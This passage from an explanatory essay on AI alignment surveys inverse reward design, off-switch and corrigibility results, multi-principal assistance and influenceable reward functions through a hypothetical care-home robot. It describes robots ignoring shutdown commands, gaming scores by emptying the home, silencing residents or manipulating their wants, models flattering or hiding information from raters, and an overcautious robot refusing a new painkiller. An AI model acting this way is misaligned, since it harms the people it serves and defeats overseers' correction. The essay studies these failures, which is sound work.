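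*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a written objective. The robot assumes that its designers chose an objective that would produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, and infers which true goals could have led them to choose it. The better the resulting behaviour scores under a possible goal, compared with the behaviour other objectives would have produced in those situations, the more probable the robot considers that goal.

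Suppose the care home's designers were thinking of a robot that could only fetch meals and call nurses. They told it to reduce unmet needs. They might have meant that only unmet need matters, or that losing a resident is also bad, by 24 units a day. A robot that can only fetch meals would behave in the same way under both goals, so the instruction doesn't show which one the designers had in mind. If the home later lets the robot control medication, the two goals recommend different things:

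| | Only unmet need matters | Losing a resident also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Give good care | −10 | −10 |
| Empty the home | 0 | −240 |

A robot that maximises its expected score will give good care if it thinks the second goal has more than a 1 in 24 chance of being right. A more cautious robot, which judges each plan by the worst score it might get, will give good care as long as it considers the second goal at all.

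Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used cautious planning of this kind in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer's objective accounted for dirt, grass and targets but not lava, which covered 5 percent of the test maps. Robots that took the objective literally often crossed the lava, while robots that treated it as evidence of what the designer wanted mostly avoided it. All the robots did worse when the objective relied on software to classify the terrain first.

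Such caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold in the researchers' example. A care robot might refuse a new painkiller because its designers had never considered one. The researchers expect that robots will need to ask their designers about new things rather than simply avoid them.

The method also fails if the stated objective was already wrong in the situations the designers had in mind, because inverse reward design assumes it is correct there, as Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper. If the designers had tested the care robot in a simulator where it could let residents die, the robot would take their choice of objective as evidence that they approved of that result.

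### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

The calculation depends on the robot's prior, which is the probability it gives each possible goal before it sees any evidence. If it gives the right goal a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability. If the probability is very low, the robot may empty the home before it has learned enough.

A human supervisor might not be able to stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off if it is uncertain about what she wants and she is reasonably rational, because it takes her decision as a sign that its plan was bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. A robot that is certain the home should be empty would dismiss an order to stop as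 a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how much damage one programming error could do. A robot has a 10 percent chance of having a wrong sign in its reward function, and in half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50, so the expected loss is 2.5. The best possible result otherwise is 2, so the expected value of using the robot is negative whatever orders the person gives. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the robot has a built-in rule to obey the command, the expected value rises to 0.9, but it becomes negative again if the robot can avoid situations where people can give the command.

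The robot can also be wrong about how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot should conclude from a person's action depends on her whole strategy, including what she would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a resident needs help half the time and never rings her call button otherwise. If she rings nine times in ten when she needs help, silence means there is a 9 percent chance that she needs it. If she has given up and rings only one time in ten, that chance is 47 percent. A robot that assumes she still rings reliably will conclude from her silence that she is fine.

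*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different wants. People may exaggerate their wants or otherwise mislead the robot to get more of its help, though they have less reason to if misleading it also means giving something up. In a care home, for example, a resident who rings constantly might get help that a quieter neighbour needs more. The game also fixes the number of people in advance, so it doesn't determine who should count.

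*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the robot in an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function, even though it is uncertain which one. If her wants are partly unformed or can't be put on a single scale, the robot will be confident about a utility function that doesn't exist. This matters less for the problem of removing people in need, because a robot can learn that people don't want to be killed without knowing exactly how they rank everything else.

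The method has become more practical. Most earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. However, agents don't necessarily learn to ask questions from ordinary training. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained several versions of a language-model agent, and in tests none had learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear. Earlier research cited in the paper attributes this to training on next-word prediction, which teaches language models to fill a gap with a guess.

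### Judging results by people's original wants

If the robot discourages a resident until she wants only a bed and a window, her current wants are easy to satisfy. Designers could avoid rewarding this by scoring the robot on what she wanted when she arrived. The recommender that penalised changes in taste was based on a similar idea.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can score higher by changing what a person wants. In its main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. If the recommender scores itself by what Bob wants at each moment and plans at least three steps ahead, its highest-scoring plan is to convert him.

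Judging by Bob's original wants prevents this, but only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the recommender first learns his tastes, it will keep him believing them, and will draw him back in if he changes his mind. A resident who arrives already discouraged by a worse home would have the same problem, because the robot would hold her to the few things she wanted on her first day.

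An agent that serves a person's original wants can still have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

They compare eight rules for deciding which wants should count and find a drawback in each.

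| Judge the robot by | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| What she wants at each moment | Rewards making her wants easier to satisfy |
| What she wants at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before then |
| What she wanted at the start | Holds her to wants she may have outgrown |
| What she would have wanted without the robot | Gives up on helping her to develop better wants, and can still reward unwelcome influence |
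| What she wants at each moment, with a ban on influencing her wants | May allow little except inaction |
| What she wants now, ignoring the future | Makes the robot less capable, and still rewards quick manipulation |
| One set of wants that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose, and the robot may still change her wants |
| Every set of wants she could come to have, each of which must prefer the robot's plan to inaction | Often allows only inaction |

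A version of this problem already arises in language models, which are usually trained on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues compare this training to judging by what a person wants at the end. A model can therefore score well by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. As a safeguard, under it the robot may not carry out a plan if any version of the resident would prefer inaction. How well this protects her again depends on what inaction means. If she would starve without the robot, every version of her prefers being fed and sedated to being left alone, so sedation is permitted. The rule also requires that no other permitted plan be at least as good for every version of her and better for at least one. Sedation can meet this requirement too, if the sedated version of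 her likes it best.

They conclude that there may be no definitive answer to which wants an AI system should serve, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

None of these rules protects the roster by itself. If the program deletes a resident's record when she dies, it also deletes her original wants. Those wants protect her only if they included wanting to live and the program keeps scoring the robot by them after her death.

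### Which routes each method closes

The table compares the four methods on the routes by which the care robot could reach a perfect score without meeting anyone's needs.

| | Removing people | Changing wants | Silencing people | Redefining who or what counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Closed, but no reason to save lives | Closed if it covers wants | Open unless it covers reports | Open unless it covers the rules |
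| Penalty for large changes | Depends on its size and baseline | Depends on its size and baseline | Mostly open | Mostly open |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Closed if the prior is good | Closed if the prior is good | Closed if the robot knows that silence can hide need | Closed if the prior is good |
| Original wants | Open unless they count after death | Mostly closed | Open | Partly closed |

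Penalties for large changes do little to prevent silencing, because silencing is often easy to reverse. A robot that disconnects a call button can reconnect it later, so a penalty that covers only irreversible changes doesn't apply.

Designers could combine methods, for example by adding a penalty for each death to a path-specific objective. If that objective ignores the whole roster, however, the penalty has no effect, because the calculation assumes the same deaths whatever the robot does. Designers would need to separate deaths from departures, so that the objective counts deaths against the robot but ignores the effect of departures on the score. The robot would then have a reason to save lives but no reason to push anyone out or keep them in, though the penalty could still lead it to discharge dying residents early or prolong unwanted treatment.
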